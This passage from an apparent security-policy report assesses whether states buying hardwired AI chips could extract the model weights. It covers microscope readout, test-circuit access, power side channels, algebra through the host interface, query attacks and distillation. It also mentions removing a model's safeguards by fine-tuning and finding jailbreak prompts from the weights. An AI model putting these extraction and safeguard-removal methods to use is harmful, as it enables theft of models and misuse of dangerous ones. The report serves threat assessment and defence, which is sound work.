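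Other researchers are trying to get around the shortage of shared images. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) studies how several companies could train one model together without showing each other their chip images. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) turns to artificial images. *A Mixture of Experts Foundation Model for Scanning Electron Microscopy Image Analysis* (2026) presents a general model for SEM images and adapts it to sharpen out-of-focus images, which could let a laboratory avoid rescanning some of the millions of tiles in a layer.

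Gehrmann and colleagues note that preparing and imaging a chip can still take weeks to months, so even retraining the software for every chip would add little to the total effort.

### What a severity score can and can't show

Hepp and colleagues developed CRESS, a system that rates attacks involving chip reverse engineering from 0 to 10. They based its scoring weights on 21 interviews with specialists, including themselves, and used 19 of those interviews for most questions.

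CRESS has five classes of attack complexity. "None" means the attacker uses the result of the reverse engineering directly, as in design theft. A "low" attack is within reach of a hobbyist, a "medium" attack is within reach of an unspecialised laboratory, and a "high" attack is within reach of a specialised one. An "extreme" attack requires practically unlimited resources, such as those of a state.

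In the closest of the six worked examples, a customer reads encryption keys from a chip's unprotected rewritable memory. Hepp and colleagues rate the complexity as medium because Courbon and colleagues reported that an ordinary laboratory has the equipment to read flash. The example scores 7.36, the highest of the six, mainly because the keys give the attacker control over the device.

The complexity classes describe what the attacker does after the reverse engineering, so we can't conclude from them that reading a hardwired model also takes medium effort. An attacker who has read out the weights already has what they wanted, so the class would be "none", however hard the readout was.

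A separate part of the score reflects how far the reverse engineering has to go, for example whether the attacker needs loose images or a full stack of aligned layers. But it doesn't depend on the node, the area or the amount of data. A ROM of 131,000 bits on an old chip and the 32 billion bits of an HC1 would get the same rating if both required aligned layers.

The formula also undervalues stolen weights. It gives a score of about 4 when the attacker is a customer, the layers are aligned, the design is secret and the only harm is the loss of intellectual property. The specialists considered the loss of intellectual property the least serious of five kinds of harm, which may be reasonable for a multiplier circuit but not for a model that cost a billion dollars to train. A CRESS score can help a chip designer compare threats to one product, but it contains no estimate of cost, time or the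 chance of success.

### Who has the equipment and skills

Companies have sold chip reverse engineering openly for decades. Torrance and James explain that US law allows it for teaching, analysis and evaluation, and that Japan and the European Union have similar rules. One such company, Chipworks, worked mostly for manufacturers studying competitors' products and lawyers looking for patent infringement. It was extracting circuits from 45 nm chips when 32 nm was the next generation, so it was much closer to the leading edge than most academic research is now.

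Much of the skill comes from practical experience. Torrance and James write that a modern laboratory has more than a hundred recipes for removing layers, each for particular processes and materials. For the encryption chip in their case study, which had only 12,000 logic gates, Chipworks marked up the entire circuit twice and compared the results to find mistakes. A new team with enough money could buy the same equipment but would probably ruin many chips while learning to use it well.

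Chip makers have similar equipment. Torrance and James point out that every chip factory has tools for checking its process and analysing failures, and that Chipworks used laboratory versions of them. Any country with an advanced chip factory therefore has people who routinely cut open chips and examine them under electron microscopes, though they usually look at small areas rather than whole dies.

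Karadağ and colleagues say the main users of hardware reverse engineering are government agencies, defence contractors and specialised companies, because the work requires skilled staff and multi-million-dollar equipment. They note that the field has no broad hobbyist community. ZEISS advertises its multi-beam microscope for reverse engineering chips to find hidden backdoors. A laboratory that can check a chip for backdoors in this way has much of what it needs to read weights.

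Multi-beam microscopes are still rare. According to Wellcome, a British research laboratory requested £15.2 million of equipment, and the main item was to be the UK's first multi-beam microscope.

China has its own commercial chip-analysis industry. The Beijing company 芯愿景 (Cellixsoft) sells chip analysis and design services, and its draft prospectus for a stock-market listing, *招股说明书（申报稿）*, covers 2019 to 2021. Foreign customers provided 9.9 million yuan in 2021, or 3.95% of revenue from its main business, which implies a total of about 250 million yuan, roughly 60% more than in 2019. That total includes chip design, so revenue from analysis alone was smaller.

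The company's main laboratory equipment came from foreign brands such as Oxford, Zeiss and Leica, and it warned investors in its prospectus that trade disputes could make advanced equipment harder to buy. It also warned that it could fall behind technically as the industry moved to 14, 7 and 5 nm.

SMIC's 7 nm process, which TechInsights identified in a Huawei phone, is stronger evidence that China can examine features as small as the HC1's, because a manufacturer can hardly develop such a process without looking closely at its own chips. This suggests that a Chinese effort could start with experienced staff and suitable tools, though it doesn't show that anyone in China can delayer an entire 6 nm die evenly or decode billions of cells.

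Restricting only multi-beam microscopes might not prevent such an effort. Fifty single-beam SEMs at $700,000 each would cost $35 million, a little less than the ten multi-beam machines in the budget. At 100 nanoseconds per pixel, they could complete the most thorough version of the 50-die readout in about 340 days, if the laboratory could prepare the samples well enough to scan them that fast.

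## Ways to copy the model without taking the chip apart

A customer who owns a working hardwired chip can run it as often as they like, measure it and connect it to any computer. They can therefore copy the model in several ways that leave the chip intact. The table compares these with a physical readout.

| Route | What it yields | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Physical readout | All the weights on the chip, apart from misreads | A specialised laboratory and spare chips |
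| Factory test circuits | Exact weights | Test access that still works after sale |
| Side channels | Exact values for a few hundred weights so far | Few calculations happening at the same time |
| Algebra through the host interface | Exact values for some matrices | A chip that sends intermediate results to a computer |
| Queries | The final layer, in scrambled form | Access to the scores of possible next tokens |
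| Distillation | A different model with similar behaviour | Many outputs and the computing power to train on them |

### Factory test circuits

The test circuits that manufacturers use to check each die usually include scan chains. A chip stores intermediate bits in small circuits called flip-flops, and a test mode links these into a long chain. The tester shifts known bits into the chain, lets the chip run for one clock tick and shifts the results out. *From Cryptography to Logic Locking* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2021) calls this access an inevitable requirement of modern chips.

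Anyone else who can switch on the test mode sees the same bits. A web page on scan security from NYU Abu Dhabi warns that attackers could misuse test circuits to reach secrets such as encryption keys or instructions hardcoded in ROM. They could copy hardwired weights the same way if the scan chain captured what the ROM's sense amplifiers read. If a single pin output 100 million bits a second, for example, copying the HC1's estimated 32 billion bits would take just over five minutes. If the chip multiplies inside the memory cells, the chain might hold only products or sums, and the customer would have to calculate the weights from those.

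IOActive's copy of a 16-kilobyte ROM through a debugging connection is a small example of what such access can give away.

A supplier can test the ROM without exposing its contents. The chip can read all its own cells and reduce them to a short checksum, which the tester compares with the expected value. A 64-bit checksum of all 32 billion bits reveals almost nothing about them, but a customer who can request checksums of a few cells at a time could work out what those cells contain. Taalas doesn't seem to have published how it tests the HC1. A mistake in the test circuits would be hard to correct, because the supplier can't redesign chips it has already delivered.

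### How power use can give away a weight

A chip uses slightly more power when more of its bits change. Suppose a circuit holds a running total of 5, receives the input 2, multiplies it by a secret weight and adds the product to the total. If the weight is 3, the total goes from 5 (0101 in binary) to 11 (1011), and three bits change. If the weight is 1, the total goes from 5 to 7 (0111), and only one bit changes.

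The attacker records the chip's power use or electromagnetic emission while it processes thousands of known inputs, because a single measurement is usually too noisy to reveal a weight. For each possible value of the weight, they predict how many bits should change on each input, then choose the value whose predictions best match the recordings. Attackers have long used this method, called correlation power analysis, against encryption keys.

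Li says the Immutable Tensor Architecture is vulnerable to power analysis because its fixed weights produce the same power pattern every time. Li estimates that the oscilloscope and probes would cost about $70,000, much less than a laboratory for physical readout, but says that recovering billions of weights would require new techniques.

### What side-channel experiments have recovered

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent physical result, recovering all 288 first-layer weights of a two-layer image network with 8-bit weights. The network ran on the GPU of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a computer for robots and other small devices, and the attack used a probe placed over the exposed silicon. Setting some inputs to zero made the result depend on one weight at a time.

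This doesn't work on a language model, because a user can choose only the tokens, and each token enters the model as a fixed list of numbers. For Llama 3.2 1B on a desktop GPU, Horvath and colleagues targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed they already knew the seven weights before it. They placed their antenna a metre away, behind glass. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They describe this as evidence that weights leak at a distance, not as a practical attack, and say that extracting a full model remains a challenge.

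Other work is on a similar scale. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a power attack that recovers a single 32-bit weight. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) targets language models but extracts prompts and output tokens, which the owner of a chip can see anyway. An experiment in *MaskedNet* (2019) is closer to fixed logic because it targets the sums inside a tree of adders. Each weight had only two possible values, and an attack on an early stage of the tree could recover four weights together. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially at later stages.

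Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, asked whether such attacks could recover a complete trained network. They simulated the leakage, so they could start with perfect measurements. Even with these, making a working copy of an eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights took 5,000 recordings, compared with fewer than ten for a standard encryption key. An 11-layer classifier took 20,000. For a 21-layer classifier with about 11 million weights, 200,000 recordings were not enough, and the computing cost had already passed $5,000.

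Qaiss and colleagues then added noise at a level estimated from an earlier physical attack. With 12.24 million recordings of another image classifier, they recovered 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer (about 293) and 1.74% of the 288 in the second (about 5).

### From hundreds of weights to billions

The HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second, so if each token gives one recording, an attacker would need about 12 minutes to collect 12 million. The attacker can use the same recordings to attack many weights. The depth of the model and the number of calculations that happen at once are harder problems.

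Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker needs to know a layer's input, which can be calculated only from the layers already recovered. The data in a classifier's later layers also varies less, so different candidate weights lead to similar predictions. In the 11-layer network, Qaiss and colleagues needed about 500 noise-free recordings for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. If the number doubled with every layer up to Llama's 32nd, the attacker would need about 540 billion, or a year of continuous output from an HC1. Real measurements are noisy, so they would take far more. But a trend from a few layers of an image classifier is a weak guide to a language model, which has 128,256 possible output tokens and whose data may vary more in the later layers.

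Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, measured how running many calculations at once affects attempts to identify weights from a chip's power use. They built multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers on an FPGA and gave all of them the same input but different weights. With a single multiplier, about 20,000 recordings were enough to identify a weight. With eight or more, even 100,000 recordings of the whole chip's power use were not enough to identify any weight. In a noise-free simulation, the limit was 15 multipliers.

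If the HC1's clock ticks a billion times a second, the chip uses about 136,000 weights per tick, so its total power use should be practically useless for finding individual weights. Brosch and colleagues point out that a probe close to the silicon might still isolate a few multipliers. If the weights of each layer were spread evenly over a thirty-second of the HC1's die, the circuits in a spot 100 micrometres wide would use at least 50 weights per tick while that layer was working. To get below eight weights per tick, the probe would have to isolate a spot less than about 40 micrometres wide.

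Some features of hardwired chips would help the attacker. Qaiss and colleagues searched a range of 16-bit floating-point numbers with about 35,000 possible values. An HC1 weight has only 8 or 64 possible values, so the attacker has far fewer candidates to test. Much of the difficulty in the simulations came from floating-point rounding, which often gives two neighbouring weights the same result. Qaiss and colleagues say that whole-number arithmetic might be easier to attack, but they didn't test it.

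Horvath and colleagues suggest adapters as a more realistic target, because an attacker who has the public base model needs only the small set of weights added to it. On a hardwired chip, recovering the adapter this way could complement a physical readout, which can't recover an adapter from SRAM. But if an adapter were 0.22% of the model's size, as in the BitROM work, one for a model with 8 billion weights would have nearly 18 million. That is about 60,000 times as many weights as Horvath and colleagues recovered.

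### Algebra through the host interface

Li's proposed chip shares the model's computation with a host computer. In each layer, the chip multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by three weight matrices to produce queries, keys and values. The host computer uses these to calculate attention, which determines how much each earlier token matters, and returns the result to the chip. Li lists only the keys and values as being sent to the computer, but the computer can't calculate attention without the queries, so a working version would presumably send those too.

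An attacker could use simple algebra to work out some of the weights from these transfers. This is an inference from the published design. Nobody has tried it on such a chip, and Li's security analysis doesn't cover it.

Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs:

output 1 = a × input 1 + b × input 2

output 2 = c × input 1 + d × input 2

Suppose the customer sends the inputs 1 and 1, and the chip returns 1 and 7. Then a + b = 1 and c + d = 7. The customer then sends 1 and −1, and the chip returns 3 and −1, so a − b = 3 and c − d = −1. Adding and subtracting these equations gives a = 2, b = −1, c = 3 and d = 4, which is the whole matrix. The two sets of inputs have to be independent, because sending 2 and 2 after 1 and 1 would only double the earlier outputs.

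Recovering a matrix with 4,096 inputs requires 4,096 independent sets of input numbers and their outputs. At 20 exchanges a second, collecting the outputs would take less than four minutes. The customer can choose the input numbers freely only in the first layer, where the host computer supplies the input directly. The three matrices that receive it have about 50 million weights, or 0.7% of a 7-billion-weight model.

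Normalization would change the result slightly. Before multiplying a list of numbers by these matrices, Llama models rescale the list to a standard size and multiply each number by a learned value. Li doesn't say whether the chip or the computer does this. If the chip does it, the customer knows the rescaling but recovers each weight multiplied by the learned value for its input. A copy can use these combined numbers directly.

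Rounding may not protect the weights either. In Li's design, the inputs have 8 bits, the weights 4 and the outputs 16. A sum of 4,096 products could reach about 4.2 million, while a 16-bit number only goes up to 32,767, so the chip might divide its results by 128. If the customer sets one input to 127 and the rest to zero, a weight of 7 gives 889 / 128 = 6.95, which rounds to 7. Every other 4-bit weight also rounds to its correct value. With coarser rounding, the customer would need more exchanges or larger combinations of inputs.

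The rest of the model is better protected. The computer supplies the attention result in every layer, but the chip then passes it through a feed-forward network. This network multiplies two intermediate results and applies a curved function, so doubling the input doesn't double the output and the equations above no longer work. The customer sees nothing more until the chip sends out the next layer's keys and values. Li says these feed-forward networks hold 60–67% of a model's weights. The customer could still use the numbers that go in and come out to train a replacement for each network separately. The replacements would behave similarly but wouldn't have the same weights. Training them would probably be much easier than training a whole model on the original's final answers.

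A designer could mostly block this method by computing attention on the chip. To speed up the system, Li suggests adding memory for the earlier keys and values, at about $8 per chip. The HC1 already keeps such intermediate results in its SRAM, so its owner probably can't use this method.

### What queries alone have recovered

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes the main example of recovering weights over a network. The attack targets the final layer, which calculates the token scores from perhaps a few thousand internal numbers.

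A toy model with one internal number and three possible tokens shows why this layer is exposed. Suppose its final weights are 2, −1 and 3. If the internal number is 2, the scores are 4, −2 and 6. If it is −1, they are −2, 1 and −3. The scores are always in the ratio 2 : −1 : 3, so an observer can work out the ratio of the weights. But the observer can't tell whether the weights are 2, −1 and 3 or 4, −2 and 6, because doubling the weights and halving the internal number gives the same scores.

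In a real model with 2,048 internal numbers, any set of scores is a mixture of 2,048 fixed patterns. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 2,048 sets can count the patterns and reconstruct the final layer, but only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. The researchers did this for OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. They also found how many internal numbers GPT-3.5 Turbo has for less than $200, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. These services didn't return complete sets of scores, so they pieced the sets together using a setting that raises the scores of chosen tokens.

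OpenAI and Google restricted their services afterwards, but a supplier can't restrict a chip it has already delivered. Li's chip sends the complete scores to the host computer for every token, so the attack would be simpler than it was in 2024. The attack would be harder if a chip returned only the chosen token. Either way, it covers only the output layer, which in Llama 3.1 8B has about 525 million weights, or 6.5% of the total.

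The 2024 paper also explains why older methods can't recover the remaining layers. Those methods make tiny changes to a network's input and look for the points where individual neurons switch on or off. A language model accepts only whole tokens and uses smoother functions without such switch points. It also includes components the methods can't handle, returns numbers of limited precision, and is far larger than the networks they have worked on.

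Progress since then has mostly been on other kinds of network. According to Qaiss and colleagues, newer attacks still rely on very precise arithmetic and fairly small, simple networks whose neurons switch on and off. A 2026 attack extends the approach to more varied networks by detecting which neurons are on from electromagnetic measurements. None of these attacks recovers the inner layers of a production language model.

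### Distillation with no one watching

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another. A customer can do this without understanding the chip. The student has its own weights and behaves like the original on the kinds of text in the student's training data.

One HC1 could produce a great deal of training text:

17,000 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds = 1.47 billion tokens a day

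A server with ten cards could produce nearly 15 billion tokens a day. These figures are for an 8-billion-weight model, and a larger one spread over many chips might run at a different speed. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which one chip would take 28 years to produce. But the customer could start from an open model that already has general language skills and use the chip's output to teach it what the secret model does better.

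A US government advisory gives an idea of how many tokens can be useful for distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and has significantly shortened their development times and lowered their costs. An HC1 produces a billion tokens in about 16 hours.

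The agencies call distillation itself a legitimate and useful research technique. They object to its unauthorised use on this scale.

Much of the activity described in the advisory is meant to avoid detection. NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that spread requests over several providers, used resellers that hide who the user is, shared premium subscriptions and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. The owner of a hardwired chip doesn't need to do any of this, because the supplier doesn't see the requests and can't suspend the account. The supplier could build a daily limit into the chip, but that would also restrict legitimate use, and speed is the main reason to buy such a chip.

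Local chips would also weaken one argument that distillation might become less useful in the long run. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects the abilities of distilled models to become less dependable as companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation. A supplier can't do either on a chip that never contacts it. However, the customer can distil only the model in the chip, and would need new chips to distil its successor.

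If a chip generates the whole response internally, the supplier could have it return only the final answer and withhold the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes first. This reasoning is some of the most useful text for copying a model, and the advisory mentions efforts to extract it. Li's chip couldn't withhold it, because the host computer chooses every token.

Distillation can also fill gaps left by other methods. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers that their simulated attack had recovered, replaced the later ones with untrained layers, and trained the resulting model on labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the less training data they needed to get within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The same approach might repair damaged layers in a physical readout of a language model, much like the retraining of withheld layers discussed earlier.

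## Whether delivering the chips delivers the weights

A state that owns working hardwired chips can already run the model continuously without the supplier seeing the requests, and it can train a substitute model on the outputs. Whether it also effectively has the weights depends on what extracting them would add, how soon extraction could succeed, and whether the model would still matter by then.

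### What recovered weights add

Anyone with a file of weights can copy it without limit, whereas each extra copy of a hardwired model requires another set of chips from the supplier. The weights in the file can also be run on other hardware, and even a trillion 4-bit weights fit in the memory of one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. A state with chip factories could also build the weights into its own hardwired chips. *AI baked into silicon* (2026), a post in the Falk AI newsletter, notes that Taalas uses a manufacturing process a few generations old, so China could conceivably make such chips.

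The policy research organisation RAND (2024) lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights to run a stolen model: computing power and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. Someone who has taken a hardwired chip apart would probably already know most of the architecture.

A state with the weights could also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. This could specialise the model for military work or remove its safeguards, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. In 2024, researchers with access to Llama 3 8B's weights removed its safeguards in about a minute on a single GPU.

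The weights can also be used to study the model's internals. A researcher who has them can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output, which makes it much easier to find prompts that get past the safeguards. Such prompts often work on related models too, so an old model read from a chip could help a state attack the supplier's current one. Li lists this among the motives for extraction, along with piracy and learning how a competitor designs its models.

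Finally, recovered weights can be trained further, which saves most of the cost of building a comparable model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Reading 50 dies, budgeted earlier at about $56 million, would cost less than either.

### Low precision and on-chip adapters

Weights read from a chip would have only a few bits each, a fairly weak obstacle to fine-tuning. QLoRA, a popular method from 2023, keeps a model's weights frozen at 4 bits and trains a small 16-bit adapter on top. Its developers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on one 48-gigabyte GPU and matched ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning on their tests. OpenAI released most of the weights of gpt-oss in a 4-bit format, and developers convert those weights to 16 bits before fine-tuning the model.

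The HC1's 3-bit weights have lost more detail, and nobody seems to have published a test of fine-tuning from its format. Li cites work in which 4-bit and even 3-bit models lost less than 1% of their accuracy, but didn't test the proposed chip's own 4-bit weights for accuracy. A state could also repair some of the loss with further training, since the weights can take any value once converted back to a 16-bit format.

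Computing power is a bigger constraint when changing all the weights. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to hold the weight itself and the values used to update it. An 8-billion-weight model needs 128 gigabytes, or two large GPUs, while a trillion-weight model needs 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 large GPUs. A state short of GPUs could therefore copy a large model and train adapters for it long before it could retrain the whole model.

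The HC1 already accepts adapters, so its owner can get some of the benefits of fine-tuning without a readout. For a public model like Llama, they can train the adapter on a GPU and load it into the chip. Training an adapter for a secret model is harder, because ordinary training works backwards through the weights to calculate how to change the adapter, and the owner doesn't have the weights.

There is a slower method that only requires running the model. The owner nudges all the adapter's numbers in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and checks which version gives better predictions. They move the adapter a little towards the better one and repeat. Researchers have fine-tuned models with up to 66 billion weights this way. Suppose it takes 20,000 steps, and each step tests both versions on 16 texts of 250 tokens:

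20,000 × 2 × 16 × 250 = 160 million tokens

At 17,000 tokens a second, one HC1 would need about 2.6 hours, if it could read text as fast as it writes and switch adapters instantly. The chip would also have to return token scores and accept any adapter the owner loads. A supplier could instead design the chip to accept only adapters it has digitally signed. *AI baked into silicon* argues that hacking the adapter memory to remove safeguards would be harder than fine-tuning an open model, but that an actor with resources could do it and a working method would spread.

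| Use | With the chips alone | With recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Private use without monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| More copies | Only by getting more chips | Unlimited, given other hardware |
| Fine-tuning | Through an adapter, if the chip accepts it | Any part of the model |
| Removing safeguards | By prompts, or perhaps an adapter | Quick and cheap |
| Internal study | From outputs only | Every weight and intermediate result |
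| Starting point for a new model | Only by distillation | Yes |

A state with many chips and few GPUs would gain less from a readout than one in the opposite position.

### How RAND rates a state attacker

RAND's report on securing model weights, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity. The lowest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The third is roughly ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The fourth, a standard operation by a leading state agency, has about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The fifth is a state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

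The earlier budget of $13 million for a single die is a little over the fourth level's limit, but most of that would pay for equipment a state may already own. The $56 million for 50 dies is well within the fifth level's limit. RAND also warns against judging a state's abilities by the full cost of an attack, because states develop tools once and use them many times. Once the base die is known, for example, reading a second single-die model would cost about $300,000, which even a third-level attacker with access to the laboratory could afford.

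RAND counts 38 ways to steal weights, including physical access to systems, defeating hardware security and military takeover. Most of its analysis of states assumes that a foreign government has to break in secretly. It adds that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services conduct operations on their own soil. The owner of a hardwired chip already has the weights in its own building, so its staff can try to extract them openly, without a break-in.

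Delivering the chips also removes some of the usual protections for weights. RAND notes that frontier models are very large files, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. With hardwired chips, a larger model only means more imaging. In a later report on protecting research ideas, RAND says that developers can centralise and secure weights, unlike ideas. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker expects developers increasingly to keep their weights only inside data centres.

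RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to withstand the fifth level of attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of requirements for AI data centres that could plausibly do so. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author Nevo, calls for a national effort to reach SL5, which suggests that developers are still some way off. A delivered chip would have to resist the same attackers without the supplier's guards, network controls or staff.

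### Little to lose, too costly to steal, or already gone

*AI baked into silicon* argues for selling hardwired chips to other countries. In its example, a country buys a million chips with a language model adapted to its society, culture and language. The country can run important services without depending on a foreign supplier, but it can't load other models, such as ones built for military purposes. If AI keeps improving, the chips will soon lose their value for advanced research but remain useful for administration and health care. Because of these limits, the seller doesn't give away too much power.

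That argument works well for the model in the example, which probably wouldn't be secret or especially dangerous, but less well for a frontier model. A chip that runs only one model can still serve many purposes, because a general model that writes software for a hospital can also write it for an army. The amount of computing isn't trivial either, since a million chips like the HC1 would draw about 200 megawatts. Most importantly, the limits on copying and on military versions disappear if the country extracts the weights, and a million identical chips would give it plenty of spares to take apart.

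*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that US export limits could push middle-tier countries towards open models and their own, less advanced AI systems, to gain some strategic autonomy. A country that only wants autonomy can download an open model, so it has reason to pay for a secret one mainly if that model is clearly better. That is also when the supplier would lose the most if the weights were read out of the chips.

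Li argues that the cost of extraction protects cheaper models, which is reasonable when the attacker is a company without a laboratory. Spending $13 million to copy a $5 million model makes no commercial sense, and the company might not be able to sell the stolen model openly. But a state may already have the laboratory, and may care more about a model's abilities than its price. For the most expensive models, Li recommends secure boot, which checks a device's software when it starts, and physical unclonable functions, but neither hides the pattern of vias from a microscope.

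The most cautious view is that a state able to open the chips should be treated as having the weights. No policy author seems to have defended this view for hardwired chips, but RAND's work supports it. RAND expects current assessments to underestimate the threat, because most advanced state attacks never become public. A readout would be particularly hard to detect because it could take place in a closed laboratory, on chips the supplier believed to be in storage.

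A serious objection to treating every chip as equivalent to a file is that a readout could turn out to be much harder than the calculations suggest. A supplier that treated them as equivalent would turn down sales that might do no harm, and the buyer could go to a less careful competitor. It would also ignore the value of delay, since a copy extracted in two years is a much smaller loss than a file handed over today.

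A supplier could try to compare the revenue from a sale with the expected loss from a readout. If a readout has a 50% chance of happening and would cause a loss of $1 billion, the expected loss is $500 million, and the sale would have to bring in more than that. For a dangerous model, however, much of the harm would fall on people outside the sale, so the supplier's accounts would understate it. The cautious view seems right as a planning assumption for a capable state and a dangerous model. For other models it is too simple, because it leaves out time.

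### How long the secret has to last

A readout does harm only if the copy is finished while the secret still matters. Let L be the number of months for which it matters, counted from when the model is finished. Let m be the time until the chips reach the buyer, and r the time from then until the buyer has a working copy:

months of exposure = L − m − r

If the result is zero or less, the copy comes too late and the secret needs no protection from readout.

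Taalas says it needs about two months to turn a model into a chip, and shipping might take another month, so m could be 3. r depends heavily on whether the laboratory already understands the base die. In the earlier budget, the one-time work takes about a year, and the repeated work takes three months for one die or a year for fifty.

The first case is a model that other models overtake within months. *AI baked into silicon* says developers release new frontier models about every six months, so this case assumes that the secret loses its value after 12 months, when an equally good model is freely available. The last column instead assumes a dangerous capability that others can't reproduce for five years.

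| Readout | Working copy after | Exposure if the secret matters for 12 months | Exposure if it matters for 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die, new base die | 18 months | None | 42 months |
| One die, known base die | 6 months | 6 months | 54 months |
| 50 dies, new base die | 27 months | None | 33 months |
| 50 dies, known base die | 15 months | None | 45 months |

A laboratory that starts from nothing and works from a single chip extracts the quickly overtaken model six months too late. If it has already decoded an open model on the same base die, it finishes with six months to spare. The large model stays safe in both cases, but only narrowly when the laboratory already knows the base die. In that case, faster microscopes could cut more than three months from the work, which would be enough to extract the large model in time.

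A model also counts as "overtaken" only if the buyer can get the weights of a better one. If the supplier releases a better model but keeps its weights secret, the old weights may still be the best the buyer can get. They could also remain useful for preparing attacks on the newer model if the two models are closely related.

Li recommends hardwiring for models that need replacing only every one to two years, such as ones for medical diagnosis or legal documents, and also for valuable proprietary models. These recommendations conflict somewhat, because a readout is worth more the longer a model stays useful. Li estimates that a readout at 28 nm takes three to six months. If manufacture and delivery take three months, a model that stays valuable for one year would still have three to six months of value left after its weights were read out, and one that stays valuable for two years would have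 15 to 18 months left.

If a model can guide a small team through making a pathogen, that guidance is no less dangerous once a newer model exists, so the usual argument that hardwired chips age quickly gives no reassurance. The weights still don't have to stay secret forever because, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out, better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed to develop a model with a given dangerous capability. If the cost of training such a model fell to a third each year, a $1 billion model would cost about $4 million after five years, and many groups could then train their own.

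A delay would still help if governments used it to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines. But the table suggests that the chips would provide at most 27 months of delay in a five-year period. For the remaining 33 months or more, the state could copy the model and remove its safeguards, and someone could steal the file from the state. Theft may be the worst of these possibilities, because a capable state might already have the dangerous knowledge, while a terrorist group that obtained the file would not have had it before.

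### Terms of delivery

The safest product is a chip hardwired with a public model. RAND says that once a model's weights are publicly available, guarding particular copies has no value, and this also applies to copies in silicon. The buyer still gets the speed and independence. The supplier only has to be careful with what it adds, such as a private adapter, and avoid reusing the base die for a secret model.

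As a compromise, the supplier can deliver older models, waiting until a model's weights need to stay secret for less time than a readout takes. With the figures above, a 50-die model on a new base die could be delivered when its weights need to stay secret for up to 24 more months. The limit falls to 12 months on a known base die, and to three months for a single known die. The supplier has to guess how fast public models will improve and how fast the buyer's laboratory can work, so it should leave a wide margin. Waiting doesn't work for a model with a lasting dangerous capability.

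The supplier could also keep the chips at a supervised site in the buyer's country. The supplier's staff or neutral inspectors would control access, and the buyer would send requests over a local connection. This would make it much harder to remove the chips secretly. But the host state would have to respect the arrangement, and RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeover. The inspectors would at least know if the chips were taken.

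A hardwired chip is worse than a GPU for this arrangement in one respect. Guards can erase a GPU's weights by cutting the power, provided that any stored copies are encrypted and the key is gone too. Mask ROM keeps its contents without power, so the guards would have to destroy every chip, including spares, before the host state got in. The host state also gives up some of the independence that made the chips attractive, because the supplier could withdraw its staff or destroy the chips during a dispute.

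Counting chips and requiring their return is easier for a buyer to accept. Inspectors would regularly check each chip by serial number, and the buyer would send back broken ones. CNAS wrote in 2024 that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department could reliably tell who held AI chips after export, so a supplier would have to set up such a system itself.

The count would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a state receives 1,000 sets of 50 different chips, or 50,000 chips. The most thorough readout in the earlier budget used 300 chips, which is 0.6% of the delivery, and one complete set is 0.1%. An inventory accurate to within 1% would not detect the loss of either amount.

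One missing set of chips may be enough, because it contains every weight of the model, but the laboratory would need to prepare the chips reliably. If each chip had a 99% chance of surviving preparation, all 50 would survive about 61% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of all 50 surviving would be practically zero, although the laboratory would still recover about half the model. It could improve its odds by practising on chips that carry an open model, since nobody would be counting those. A chip can't be put back after a readout, so an honest count would eventually reveal the loss, but the supplier couldn't recall the file of extracted weights.

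The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests technical conditions for ordinary AI chips, including location checks, metering, sale in fixed sets and offline licences. Applied to a hardwired chip, location checks could show that it had moved or stopped responding, and an offline licence could make it stop working unless the buyer renewed. These measures could limit how the buyer uses the model, but the weights would remain in the chip's vias after the licence expired. To protect them, the supplier would have to find the missing chip before the laboratory finished extracting the weights.

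### Export rules in the United States and China

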